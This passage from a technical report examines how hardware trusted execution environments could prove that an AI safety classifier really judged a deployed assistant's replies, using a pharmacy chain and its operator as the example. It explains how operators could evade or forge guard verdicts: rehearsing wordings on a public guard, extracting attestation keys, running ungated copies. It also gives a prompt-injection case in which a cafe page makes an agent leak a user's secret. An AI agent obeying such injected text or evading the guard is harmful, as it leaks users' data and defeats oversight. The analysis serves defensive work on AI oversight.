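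Rehearsals are hard to detect because they don't appear in the official log. An operator can download a public guard model, try different wordings on its own computer, and submit only the version that passes. The log then contains one attempt and one "safe" verdict. With fixed decoding settings, the rehearsal reliably predicts the official result. If the weights are secret and exist only on attested machines, the operator has to practise on a different guard model, which is less reliable but can still help.

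### Making release depend on the verdict

An operator can obtain a signed "unsafe" verdict, log it faithfully and send the reply anyway. Shiina and colleagues give an example of a leak that a log records but does not prevent. A user gives an agent a secret and asks it not to pass the secret on. When the user later asks for a café's opening hours, hidden instructions on the café's web page cause the agent to send the secret to an outside address. The agent's answer mentions only the opening hours. The user can find the leak in the log, but only after the secret has been sent.

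To prevent a release, the operator needs a gate inside the TEE, like the gates in difflabai's design. Combined with a log of verdicts, it could work as follows:

1. The assistant's reply enters the TEE, and the gate holds it there.
2. The guard judges the reply together with the conversation.
3. If the guard flags the reply or returns no verdict, the gate withholds it and prepares a fixed refusal message in its place.
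4. The gate writes the verdict to the log and waits for confirmation.
5. The gate signs the verdict and the outgoing message together and sends them to the customer.

CORDE enforces a similar order through the types in its code, which are labels that determine what a program may do with each piece of data. The code can send out user data only as a special type of value, which the library creates after the log confirms the record. Sending uses up the value, so one confirmation can't cover two messages. A gate could similarly send out only values of an "approved reply" type. Shiina and colleagues also ran an automatic check for other ways the code might leak data, and made log entries fail on purpose to confirm that nothing was sent. They point out that these tests are not a formal security proof.

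A gate can also release part of a result. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes an engineering calculation on confidential material data, where the system may return only the maximum temperature, the pressure drop or error bounds. It treats attesting a calculation and checking its result as separate tasks. A safety gate needs to separate them too, because a reply from a correctly attested assistant can still be harmful.

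The gate controls only what passes through it, so the operator could run a second copy of the assistant without a gate and connect some customers to that. The chain can prevent this on its own website by displaying only messages that carry the gate's signature. For an agent, the measured software can keep the password to the ordering system inside the TEE, so orders can reach the system only through the gate. Neither measure covers a message the operator sends by email or a second password left on another server.

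The gate also acts on the guard's verdicts when they are wrong. With Llama Guard 3's error rates, customers would lose 1,089 harmless replies out of 10,000, and the operator would soon want to raise the threshold. The chain would see the new threshold in every verdict and could object, but it would have to decide how many missed harms to accept in exchange for losing fewer harmless replies.

### Which claims a proof supports

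The table assumes sound hardware, a sound software image, and verdicts with all the fields in the pharmacy example.

| Status | Claim | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The guard with this weights hash gave this verdict | The measured software hashes the weights it uses and signs the verdict they produce |
| Proved | The guard applied this policy and this threshold | The signature covers both |
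| Proved | The guard judged exactly the text with this content hash | The signature covers the hash of the bytes that the guard received |
| Proved under stated conditions | The customer saw the text that the guard judged | The customer or the chain hashes its own copy |
| Proved under stated conditions | The guard received the whole conversation | The hash covers every message, and the chain has its own transcript |
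| Proved under stated conditions | The operator is hiding no logged verdict | One log numbers all verdicts and signs the latest number, and the chain checks that the guard uses that log |
| Proved under stated conditions | Every message that customers saw passed the guard or was a fixed refusal | The chain's website displays only messages with the gate's signature, and the operator has no other channel |
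| Proved under stated conditions | The guard catches a certain share of harmful texts | An attested test used the same weights, policy and threshold; the figure holds for that test set |
| Not proved | The reply is safe | Guards make errors |
| Not proved | The guard has no backdoor | The hash identifies the weights, whatever they learned in training |
| Not proved | The operator did not rehearse on another copy of the guard | Reviews outside the attested system leave no record |
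| Not proved | The customer has no other conversations or accounts that would change the verdict | The hash covers only what the operator submitted |

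## Trust in the software image and its settings

The measurements in a quote are long strings of digits, and the pharmacy chain can't interpret them until someone establishes which software produces them and what that software does. Users of Jin and colleagues' system can work this out from its published code, but few deployed services make it this easy.

### From source code to reference value

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide image building into three steps. A compiler turns the source code into a program, unless the code is in an interpreted language such as Python. A second tool packs the program and its libraries into a container image. A third tool turns the container image into the image the TEE will load, and the builder calculates the reference value from this final image.

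Ordinary builds rarely produce the same file twice. The tools may write the current time into the output, store files in a different order, or download whichever version of a library is newest. Each of these differences changes the hash. In a reproducible build, the developer removes them, for example by fixing the timestamps and specifying the exact version of every library. Anyone who builds the same source code then gets a bit-for-bit identical image.

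The operator can then publish the guard's image, and the chain, or a consultant it trusts, can build its own copy and compare the two. If they match, it doesn't matter who built the copy that runs. But all three steps have to be reproducible, because a container tool that records the time will change the hash even if the compiler's output is identical.

A successful rebuild links the measurement to the source code, but somebody still has to read that code. The build tools must also be trustworthy, because two builders who use the same corrupted compiler will get the same corrupted image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about enclave build tools that developers downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They also advise developers to start from an empty container image and add only what the program needs. A guard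 that runs on a GPU needs at least a driver and an inference library, so its reviewers would still have to account for a lot of other people's code.

The chain could also use reference values that someone else publishes. Cohere publishes signed policies that list the expected measurements for each version of its software. On AMD hardware, the customer's proxy installs a policy only if its signature links it to the official release process and to Rekor, a public log of software signatures. The signature shows where the policy came from, but not whether the software is trustworthy. Cohere says its code is open source and reproducibly built so that customers or an independent party can check the measurements, but it doesn't name an independent party that has done so.

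### When outsiders cannot rebuild the image

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarises users' messages inside TEEs, has no reproducible build from public sources. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a list of Trail of Bits' audit findings, rates this problem as high-severity. In April 2026 Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

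Without a reproducible build, outsiders can still use binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or have a third party build the image and vouch for it. Binary analysis takes skill and can miss a small change, and with a third-party build, outsiders must trust the third party instead.

If the pharmacy chain's operator built its guard this way, the chain would have to trust the operator not to add anything to the image, and to keep intruders out of the computers that build it. A dishonest operator could publish harmless source code but build the image from a version with one extra line. The hardware would measure that image correctly, and the measurement would match the reference value the operator had published.

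### Settings that can undermine a valid quote

Even an honest program can run with settings that let the operator interfere. The table shows which of these settings a quote reveals.

| Setting | What the operator could do | Does the quote reveal it? | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug mode | Read the signing key from memory | Yes, on TDX as an attribute | Any verifier that checks the attribute |
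| Remote login | Log in and alter the running guard | Only through the image's hash | Someone who inspects the image for a login service |
| Unmeasured start-up arguments | Load extra code or change the threshold | No | Someone who reads the start-up code |
| Containers or prompts loaded after launch | Run a different guard or policy | Only if measured software records their hashes | A verifier that compares those hashes |
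| Outgoing network access | Send out the signing key or fetch verdicts from elsewhere | Only through the image's hash | Someone who inspects the image and its network rules |
| Automatic updates | Replace software after the measurement | No, unless the updater records each change | Someone who finds the updater in the image |
| A verifier that accepts too many versions | Run an old image with a known flaw | Yes, the old measurement is in the quote | Someone who reviews the list of accepted values |

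Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes virtual machines that don't allow remote login. Engineers diagnose faults through a small measured program that offers a fixed set of operations and limits how often they can use some of them. Application log messages leave the machine only if they match an approved pattern, and those patterns are part of the measured image. But logs leave unfiltered until the machine has created the key for its encrypted connections, so a guard built this way should create its verdict-signing key only after the filters are on.

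**Start-up arguments.** Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp system read environment variables (named settings for a program) from a file loaded after the measurement. An insider could have set LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes Linux load an extra library into a program as it starts, and run malicious code inside the TEE while the attestation remained valid. Meta now rejects dangerous variables such as this one and allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in the rest.

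That fix would not be enough for a guard. A setting like "THRESHOLD=0.9" contains only permitted characters and loads no code, but it would let most borderline replies through. The guard's threshold therefore has to be in the measured image or in every signed verdict.

The host also supplies the ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. Trail of Bits found that the measurement did not cover these either. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to protected memory, and the virtual machine would have granted that access. Meta's new bootloader checks the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

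**Containers.** Many cloud systems start a general-purpose virtual machine first and choose its containers later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that in c8s, the company's cluster system, two workloads on the same machine have the same launch attestation even if their containers differ. Confidential AI therefore releases decryption keys only to a workload that proves which container image it runs and with which arguments. The arguments matter for a guard too, because a single argument could determine which size of Qwen3Guard the same container loads.

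Whatever the software loads from disk still needs to be hashed, even if the disk is encrypted. Trail of Bits has disclosed vulnerabilities in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a common Linux disk-encryption format. An attacker with access to the disks could extract confidential data and change the disks' contents.

**Prompts and agents.** The private agent in Proof-of-Guardrail also loads after the measurement. Jin and colleagues warn that the agent must not be able to run commands inside the enclave, and their remedy is to admit only prompts that can't execute. A user can check the wrapper's source code to see whether it enforces this rule.

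The rule may not be enough for an agent that has tools. If the measured software includes a tool that runs shell commands, a private prompt can instruct the agent to use it. The guardrail in Jin and colleagues' design can inspect tool calls, but a model trained to recognise harmful text may not flag a command that edits a file. The measured image should therefore leave out such tools or run them where they can't reach the guardrail or the attestation server.

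**Network access.** The security firm NCC Group also audited the WhatsApp service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hypervisor could have attached extra network interfaces to the virtual machine, through which private data could have leaked. Meta fixed this. Its base image now has no network interfaces and exchanges data with the host through a few controlled channels.

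For a guard, incoming data is as dangerous as a leak. If the software can contact the operator's server, it can fetch the verdict from there and sign whatever it receives. On AWS Nitro Enclaves, a proxy outside the enclave has a list of the services the enclave may contact. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this list may be too broad or out of date. The operator also controls the proxy, so the chain should rely on restrictions inside the measured image instead.

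**Automatic updates.** A virtual machine that installs new libraries after launch may run different software with the same launch measurement. Meta avoids this by starting new virtual machines with the new software, sending new traffic to them and shutting down the old ones. Each machine loads its application container once, at boot, and has to restart to load another.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack called "bring your own vulnerable enclave", in which the attacker runs a retired image with a known flaw. The image can still pass verification because its attestation quote is genuine and its measurement was once on everybody's approved list. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that an attacker could have used old WhatsApp images in this way indefinitely. Meta's log entries for its images now expire after weeks for the base image and months for the models. Meta also publishes a list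 of revoked images every three hours, and clients reject any image on it.

### Transparency logs for software images

An operator that publishes reference values on its own website can show different customers different values. It could build a special image with a weakened guard for the pharmacy chain and give the chain a page that lists only that image. The chain's check would succeed, and no other customer would see the image.

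A transparency log makes this harder to hide. The chain's verifier accepts an image only with proof that its hash is in a public log. To use the special image, the operator has to add its hash to the log, where a researcher can compare the entries with the published releases and ask about any that don't match. The operator can still use the image but can't remove its entry from the log.

For WhatsApp, the internet company Cloudflare runs the log. Meta archives each new component, sends its hash to Cloudflare and receives a signature. The virtual machine includes these signatures with its attestation, and the WhatsApp app checks them before it sends any messages. Each kind of component has a separate section of the log, called a namespace. Trail of Bits rated the system's original failure to enforce these namespaces as high severity. Without enforcement, an image that Meta had logged for one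 job might have passed as the image for another.

The log's operator could also cheat by signing an entry and hiding it from researchers. Many transparency logs make this detectable with a Merkle tree, because people can compare its root hash to check whether they have seen the same log. Meta states that Cloudflare's log is a simple list without such a tree. Users therefore depend on Cloudflare's honesty. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that attacks on individual users are infeasible only if Meta does not collude with a third party such as Cloudflare.

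A logged hash is of little use if researchers can't obtain the file. Meta says it will release its programs to eligible researchers, but the release may sometimes take about 90 days, for example when a supplier has asked Meta to keep a security fix confidential. A base image expires within weeks, so it could go out of use before any outsider has examined it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the full report of Trail of Bits' audit, recommends that Meta commit to a maximum delay. If Meta can't release an image in time, the report recommends that an independent reviewer examine the changes and publish the result.

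Meta keeps its models and system prompts private. Researchers can see from the log that a model's hash has changed, but not what the new model does. This matters for safety classifiers because the WhatsApp service includes one. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe an "Output Guard" model that runs in its own TEE with an NVIDIA GPU and checks whether each summary meets Meta's standards.

WhatsApp's guard is probably the largest deployment that resembles what the pharmacy chain wants, but it gives outsiders no verdict to check. Meta designed the service so that nobody, including Meta, can infer a classifier's output, even from the amount of traffic. That makes sense for private messages, but a company that wanted to prove its verdicts to a client would have to export them.

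### What published audits found

Six consultants from Trail of Bits reviewed the WhatsApp system in February 2025, before its launch, and checked Meta's fixes in April and May. They published their final report on August 26, 2025. The report lists 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four, including two high-severity ones. The eight it left unresolved were of low or informational severity.

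NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the same service in the first half of 2025, and its report is also dated August 26. Meta fixed 16 of the report's 21 findings and accepted the risk of four others. One low-risk finding remained open because development was still under way.

One of Trail of Bits' high-severity findings was that the servers running the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation. Hess and colleagues recommended another review once Meta had finished that part. Meta now says that at start-up the virtual machine compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if they don't match.

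These audits are good evidence that outside review works, because the auditors found serious faults and Meta repaired most of them before users depended on the system. They are weaker evidence about the software running today, because Meta releases a new base image every week and the version Trail of Bits examined in February 2025 is dozens of releases old. Hess and colleagues also did not comprehensively analyse the open-source software under the Output Guard.

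NCC Group's audit of Google's Private AI Compute shows why an audit's scope matters. The system lets phones use larger models in Google's cloud and aims to keep the data as private as it would be on the phone. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), published on November 11, describes a review in several phases, on which ten consultants spent 100 person-days between April and September. They covered the system's architecture, encrypted channels and AI safety modules, among other parts, but not the phone apps or the confidential computing platform based on AMD SEV-SNP. An audit of the pharmacy chain's operator with the same exclusions could miss most of the faults in the table of settings.

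The chain should therefore ask its auditor for the measurement of the audited image. It can then compare that value with the one in each quote to check whether the audit applies to the software that gave the verdict.

### Updating the guard

A new version of the guard or a security fix in a library can change the measurement. The chain and the operator need to agree in advance on which new measurements the chain will accept.

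The strictest policy is to pin versions. The chain accepts only the exact measurements on its list and must approve any addition. The operator can't change anything unnoticed, but an urgent fix has to wait for the chain's approval, and until then the operator must either run software with a known flaw or stop the service. A chain without security staff may end up approving every request unread, so pinning would no longer protect it.

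The chain could instead accept any image that a named party has signed and entered in a public log, as Cohere's proxy does with new policies. Fixes then take effect at once. But a dishonest signer, or anyone who steals the signing key, can get a bad image accepted just as quickly. This can be detected afterwards, but only if someone checks the log. Hess and colleagues call for public tools that automatically collect, check and archive everything in such logs, because few people will do so by hand.

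A notice period is a compromise between the two. The operator might log a new image on October 5, and the chain's verifier would accept it from October 19 unless the chain objected. The chain would have two weeks to rebuild the image, read the changes and run a fixed set of test replies through both versions. Those tests matter even for a routine library update, because small differences in rounding can change a verdict near the threshold. The contract could waive the notice period for urgent fixes if an independent reviewer has examined the change and signed a statement about it.

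If the chain pins only the weights, policy and threshold, which rarely change, and the operator can update everything else freely, the operator could install software that reports the pinned hash while running another model. Meta's separate namespaces and expiry periods allow a similar division, with the base image released often and the models occasionally. The chain can relax the rules for other components only if the part that loads the weights and signs the verdicts is small, changes rarely and stays pinned, and if the other components can't alter that part or the guard's memory.

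Auditors also need access to retired versions. If a customer complains in 2027 about a reply from October 2026, an auditor will need the image, the source code and the approved list from that day. The auditor should check the verdict against the list as it was then, since the image will have expired long before the complaint. But if researchers have since found a flaw that let operators forge verdicts, the image's earlier approval is no longer enough to show that the verdict is genuine, and the auditor will need other evidence.

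## Trust in chip makers and cloud providers

Even if the pharmacy chain rebuilds the operator's image and reads all of its code, every check it makes still depends on a certificate from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or AWS. The chain can't take a processor apart to see whether it works as described, so it has to trust the vendor. Depending on where the server is, it may also have to trust whoever can open its case.

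### What the chain takes on trust

**Factory keys.** A chip's signatures depend on secrets that its maker fuses into the silicon, and anyone who learns those secrets can sign as that chip. In August 2024 a researcher affiliated with the security firm Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted two root keys of Intel SGX. Intel (2024) replied that the tests relied on physical access to machines without the latest fixes. In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the same firm claimed to have extracted another key from Gemini Lake, a platform for Pentium and Celeron processors. Intel (2026) explains that this "Global Wrapping Key" decrypts a device's own SGX key, and that the issue doesn't extend to TDX. The chain's server would be safe, but such a leak could endanger a whole product line instead of one chip.

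Vendors may also keep copies of the secrets. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly do, and that a government could force them to hand the copies over. The author, who works for Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, admits that this is speculation.

If an error, a break-in or a court order led Intel to certify a key that somebody held outside any processor, attestation quotes signed with that key would pass verification. The safety classifier's measurements would not reveal the problem.

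In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) describe AMD's secure processor as the root of trust for its platforms and note that AMD alone controls the firmware on it. They wanted to study how Intel and AMD check that a motherboard's untrusted firmware has configured the processor's internal connections correctly. They gave up on Intel's check because it is proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published documentation and open-source reference code, and they found a serious flaw there.

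In Chantasantitam and colleagues' PAL\*M protocol, the verifier consults Intel and NVIDIA about the evidence. NVIDIA makes the GPU and also runs the service that appraises it. If that service wrongly approved a GPU, there would probably be no other check in the chain to catch the mistake. Cloud providers run similar services. The Ritual essay calls Microsoft's a black box because customers get Microsoft's signature instead of hardware evidence they can check themselves.

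### What one leaked key permits

In October 2025 a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Poster*. The group extracted the provisioning certification key, which certifies the key that signs quotes, from a server with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest. They could then certify their own signing keys and produce a valid quote with any contents. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of their forged quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at the highest trust level.

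An operator with such a key could issue a quote that lists the published guard's measurements and certifies a verdict key stored on an ordinary laptop. It could then sign "safe" for every reply without loading a guard. The quote would pass every check in the chain, including those on the measurements and the nonce. All the fields in each verdict would also look right, because the operator would have copied them from the contract.

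The GPU's attestation would not reveal a false CPU quote. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's checks while running their workloads without any TEE. The software that binds the GPU's attestation to the CPU quote is attested only by that quote, so a false quote makes the binding worthless.

The forger also doesn't need to keep using the machine that leaked the key. With the extracted keys, any hacker can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code in the open, according to the WireTap researchers, who developed an earlier attack on SGX. Their statement is quoted in a forum post, *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*. A forged quote still carries the identity of the processor whose key leaked, so a relying party that accepts only certain processors can reject it.

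### When the operator owns the machine

The pharmacy chain can be compared with a hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine to keep patient records from a cloud provider's staff. The hospital chooses the provider, which has a reputation to protect and little use for the records. An attacker has to break into the particular machine that holds the records.

The chain of trust has to protect against its own operator, who may own the server, gains from a false verdict, and can work on the hardware in private for months. A key from any suitable processor is enough, including one bought second-hand for the purpose, so the operator doesn't have to break the machine that runs the classifier. Chuang and colleagues built their attack equipment for less than $1,000, while an earlier study had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

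Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they claim to offer. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It says it published these limits in 2021 and that relying parties should understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. AMD refers to a table of excluded attacks in its technical paper.

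The vendors have a good argument for using weaker memory encryption on servers. Chuang and colleagues explain that the older version of SGX, on personal computers, had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. The guard's 16 gigabytes of weights would not fit in the older version, so the weaker encryption is part of what makes an attested guard practical.

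Critics object to how people sell and use TEEs. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) lists blockchains, finance, defence contracting and AI among the fields that rely on them, and contrasts the vendors' assurances with how easily cheap physical attacks succeed. Chuang and colleagues note that server TEEs depend on the operator for physical security, yet many applications adopt TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. The Ritual essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that removing the host from the trust boundary was a bad aim from the start, and that the realistic benefit is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

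The vendors are right about what they promised, but their exclusion covers the party the pharmacy chain wants to check. Chantasantitam and colleagues make a similar exclusion. They assume an adversary who controls all the software on the host, but they leave out physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another.

The chain's position improves if the guard runs at a cloud provider that is independent of the operator.

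| | Operator's own server | Virtual machine at an independent cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the hardware | The operator's staff, in private | The cloud's staff, under guard and surveillance |
| Who controls the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | The operator | The cloud |
| Who could forge a quote | The operator alone | The cloud or an insider there; also the operator, unless the evidence shows where the machine is |
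| What shows where the machine is | Only what the operator supplies | A signature from the cloud, if it offers one |

Renting a whole physical server falls between the two. The hosting company guards the hardware, but the operator normally runs its own hypervisor, and control of the hypervisor is enough to carry out some of the attacks below.

### Hardware breaks in 2025 and 2026

These attacks need physical access to the server:

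- WireTap (September 2025) exposed the SGX attestation keys of older Intel servers, and Intel declared it out of scope and planned no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
- Battering RAM (2025) let attackers read and write SGX-protected memory, and Intel gave the same answer, adding that a memory-integrity mode on newer processors offers some protection.
- AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* covers a related attack on the secrecy and integrity of AMD's confidential virtual machines, for which AMD planned no fix.
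- TEE.fail (October 2025) exposed attestation keys on newer Intel servers and signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's position unchanged and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) promised no mitigation.
- AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, reports that attackers might run their own code on AMD's secure processor, and AMD supplied fixes even though it considers the attack out of scope.
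- DDRop (September 2026) broke the assumption that a processor reads the latest contents of its memory, and both vendors again called it out of scope.

DDRop is the newest attack and one of the most worrying for attested verdicts. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used it to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. The attacker needs software control of the server, brief physical access and a device that costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited.

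Other attacks need only control of the host's software:

- In October 2025 AMD disclosed that an administrator could undermine the integrity of a confidential virtual machine's memory while the platform was starting up, a flaw for which Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists firmware updates.
- StackWarp (January 2026), described in The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), let a malicious host run its own code inside AMD's confidential virtual machines, and AMD had released processor updates in July and October 2025.
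- In February, AMD (2026) listed further flaws through which a privileged attacker could damage the integrity of protected memory, and recommended firmware updates.
- TDXRay (April 2026) let a malicious host infer secrets from Intel's confidential virtual machines, and Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the defence to the software inside them.
- Fabricked, the flaw that Schlüter and colleagues found, let a host that controlled the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware forge AMD attestation reports, and AMD issued firmware fixes.

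Fabricked worked every time and required no code inside the victim's virtual machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), a second paper from the same ETH Zurich group, reports another way for a hypervisor to mislead AMD's secure processor.

More of the software attacks that break integrity target AMD than Intel. This may be partly because AMD's platform is easier to study, since Schlüter and colleagues had to abandon the same investigation on Intel. This evidence alone isn't enough reason to choose Intel for the chain.

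Official severity ratings are also a poor guide to the risk from an operator that runs its own server. StackWarp scored 4.6 out of 10 and Fabricked 5.9, in part because an attacker needs administrator privileges, which such an operator already has.

Attacks that only leak information can also matter, because a host that infers the guard's verdict-signing key can forge verdicts without compromising Intel's keys. AMD's *SNPeek* takes much the same position as Intel on such leaks, calling the techniques in one research toolkit known and out of scope. The guard's programmers therefore have to use signing code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on the key. Even this isn't always enough, because Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from code written to run in constant time.

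These are mostly researchers' demonstrations. They are evidence of what a dishonest operator could do, and leave open how often anyone does it.

### Recovery after a flaw

When a flaw is in firmware, the vendor releases a fix, the operator installs it, and the relying party raises the lowest firmware version it accepts. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the advisory on Fabricked, lists the minimum version for each processor family. For the EPYC 9005 series, the chain should require version 5 or later of the relevant firmware component. An unpatched server then fails the check, even if its signature is valid.

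Version numbers don't always show whether a server has the fix. AMD's fix for the August flaw in its secure processor left the boot loader's version number unchanged on one processor family. AMD has verifiers check for this fix using a separate bit in the platform information. Google reported an earlier flaw that let an attacker load malicious microcode, and AMD also made the fix for that flaw visible in the attestation report. The chain's verifier must be updated to check each of these signals.

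Vendors sometimes change what they publish about a platform. After the Gemini Lake claim, Intel said it would update its certification service so that the entry for those processors points to a security advisory. Verifiers that fetch the current status can then reject the platform or accept it with a warning, depending on their policy.

Intel has no such remedy for TEE.fail. It told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption on existing processors. The stolen key came from a fully updated server, so raising the minimum version wouldn't exclude it. Intel could revoke the certificate of a processor whose key had leaked, but only if it learned of the leak. An operator that has extracted a key from its own server has a strong reason to keep that secret, so an empty revocation list is weak evidence that no keys have leaked.

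### Verdicts signed before the flaw was known

The Fabricked case shows that old verdicts may have been open to forgery months before the public learned of the flaw. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about it in August 2025. AMD released the fix for the EPYC 9005 series on November 26 and published its advisory on April 14, 2026. If the pharmacy chain's operator had run the guard on its own EPYC 9005 server from September 2025 onwards, and the chain had accepted every verdict, it would have done so for more than seven months before a public advisory warned that the operator could have forged them.

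Once the advisory is out, the chain can go back through the attestation reports it has kept. The flaw doesn't weaken reports that show the fixed firmware. For the others, it matters who controlled the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware. If the operator did, those verdicts are no better than the operator's word. If an independent cloud provider did, they are still fairly good evidence, because the operator would have needed the provider's help to exploit the flaw. A chain that kept only the verdicts couldn't make this distinction.

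It is harder to know when a physical attack could first have been used. Researchers published TEE.fail in October 2025, but the processors had contained the weakness since manufacture, so earlier verdicts could also have been forged. A verdict from August 2025 is still somewhat more trustworthy than one from August 2026, because fewer people knew how to forge it.

A stolen key also lets its holder backdate verdicts. If the operator extracts a key in 2027, it can produce a verdict that appears to come from October 2026. Recording each verdict when it is issued, in a log the operator doesn't control, would prevent this because a verdict invented later would have no entry from that time. The log wouldn't help if the operator already had the key in October 2026.

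The contract should say what happens to verdicts that later stop being reliable evidence. It could require the operator to keep the reviewed texts for some years, so that an auditor can run a public guard on them again, and to tell the chain within days when an advisory affects the operator's servers. Without such terms, the two companies would argue about the value of the old evidence during a dispute over a harmful reply.

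### Moving the machine out of the operator's hands

The most useful remedy for weaknesses in the chain of trust is to have someone other than the operator look after the hardware. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at large data centres. It argues that a physical attack there would be "loud", since someone would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a live server and retrieve the results, and several people would probably know about it. An operator that keeps the hardware on its own premises would need only a technician it trusts to carry out the same attack.

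But the chain then has to trust the cloud provider, whose software may be closed. According to the essay, Google publishes the firmware of its confidential virtual machines as a signed program without the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Governments can also compel a cloud provider to cooperate in secret. In 2023, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are demands for records that come with a gag order. Such secret cooperation matters more for the privacy of customers' questions about their medicines than for the verdicts, which few governments would have reason to forge.

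Some people find this remedy unsatisfying. One reader of the essay asked whether its message was that TEEs don't work and everyone should simply trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author answered that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, and that using a large cloud removes this weakness but concentrates trust in a few companies. The pharmacy chain still benefits, because a cloud provider with thousands of customers has much less to gain from a false "safe" than the operator does.

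### Proof of where the machine is

Hosting the guard with a cloud provider helps only if the chain can confirm that it runs there. Otherwise, the operator could claim to use Google's data centre and forge the guard's quotes with a key extracted from a server in its own office. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports a related problem found by a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Attestation establishes which software runs but not on which server, so an attacker can divert a client's encrypted connection to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of binding the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

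Cloud providers offer different guarantees. AWS signs Nitro attestation documents itself, so one check verifies both the software and the host. The Ritual essay points out that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an AWS insider with access to the hardware. Microsoft adds a certificate chain to show that a virtual machine runs in Azure, but the TDX launch measurement covers Microsoft's own software layer instead of the customer's system. When the essay appeared, Google signed nothing that linked an ordinary TDX virtual machine to its data centres, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a quote that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on such a link. Its separate Confidential Space service, which runs customers' containers, issues tokens signed by Google.

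Intel has specified a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each processor's quote contains an identifier, and the company that controls the server signs a statement about that identifier. Resetting the platform to its factory state creates a new identifier, so statements about the old one and quotes forged under it no longer count. A hosting company that buys a used server should therefore reset it before endorsing it. The tools weren't ready when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

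The endorsement shows who controls a machine, but not whether that party is honest. The pharmacy chain should accept an endorsement from an independent hosting company but ignore one from its own operator.

Proof of Cloud, a project of several blockchain companies, is for cases where the host won't sign anything. Human witnesses inspect a server and record that it belongs to a particular provider. Only this manual level was working when the essay appeared. Visiting every processor is slow, though visiting a single guard server might be practical. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter measure, in which users accept only specific processors they know are in safe places. Since each key belongs to one processor, a short list would exclude keys stolen from processors not on it.

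After TEE.fail, practitioners largely settled on such restrictions. According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response already screened its operators or began to do so. Secret Network, one of the networks attacked, lets servers hosted on Azure join without manual approval, but other servers must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote.

### Two vendors and short-lived keys

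The chain could also require two verdicts on each reply, from copies of the guard on hardware from different vendors. An operator would then need to break both, so a wrongly issued Intel certificate or a flaw like Fabricked would no longer be enough. The Ritual essay explains that this approach suits verdicts better than secrets, because one honest operator is enough to expose a false result when several run the same job, while any operator who holds a secret can leak it.

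Using chips from two vendors adds less protection if both servers are in the operator's own building, because the physical attack TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD. The second copy should therefore be at another company's site. Both copies may also use NVIDIA GPUs, in which case a flaw in NVIDIA's attestation would affect both verdicts. Even two untampered guards may disagree on a borderline reply because of rounding, so the contract has to specify how to resolve disagreements, for example by using the stricter verdict.

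A related approach is to rely mainly on several independent signers. *Crossroads* (Austgen, Vilardell and Juels, 2026) does this in a system for moving assets between blockchains. Citing attacks that allow forged attestations, it splits each signing key among a committee so that no member can sign alone, and uses TEEs only as an optional second layer. A committee that reviewed the chain's replies would have to run the guard several times; otherwise it would only be countersigning the operator's claim.

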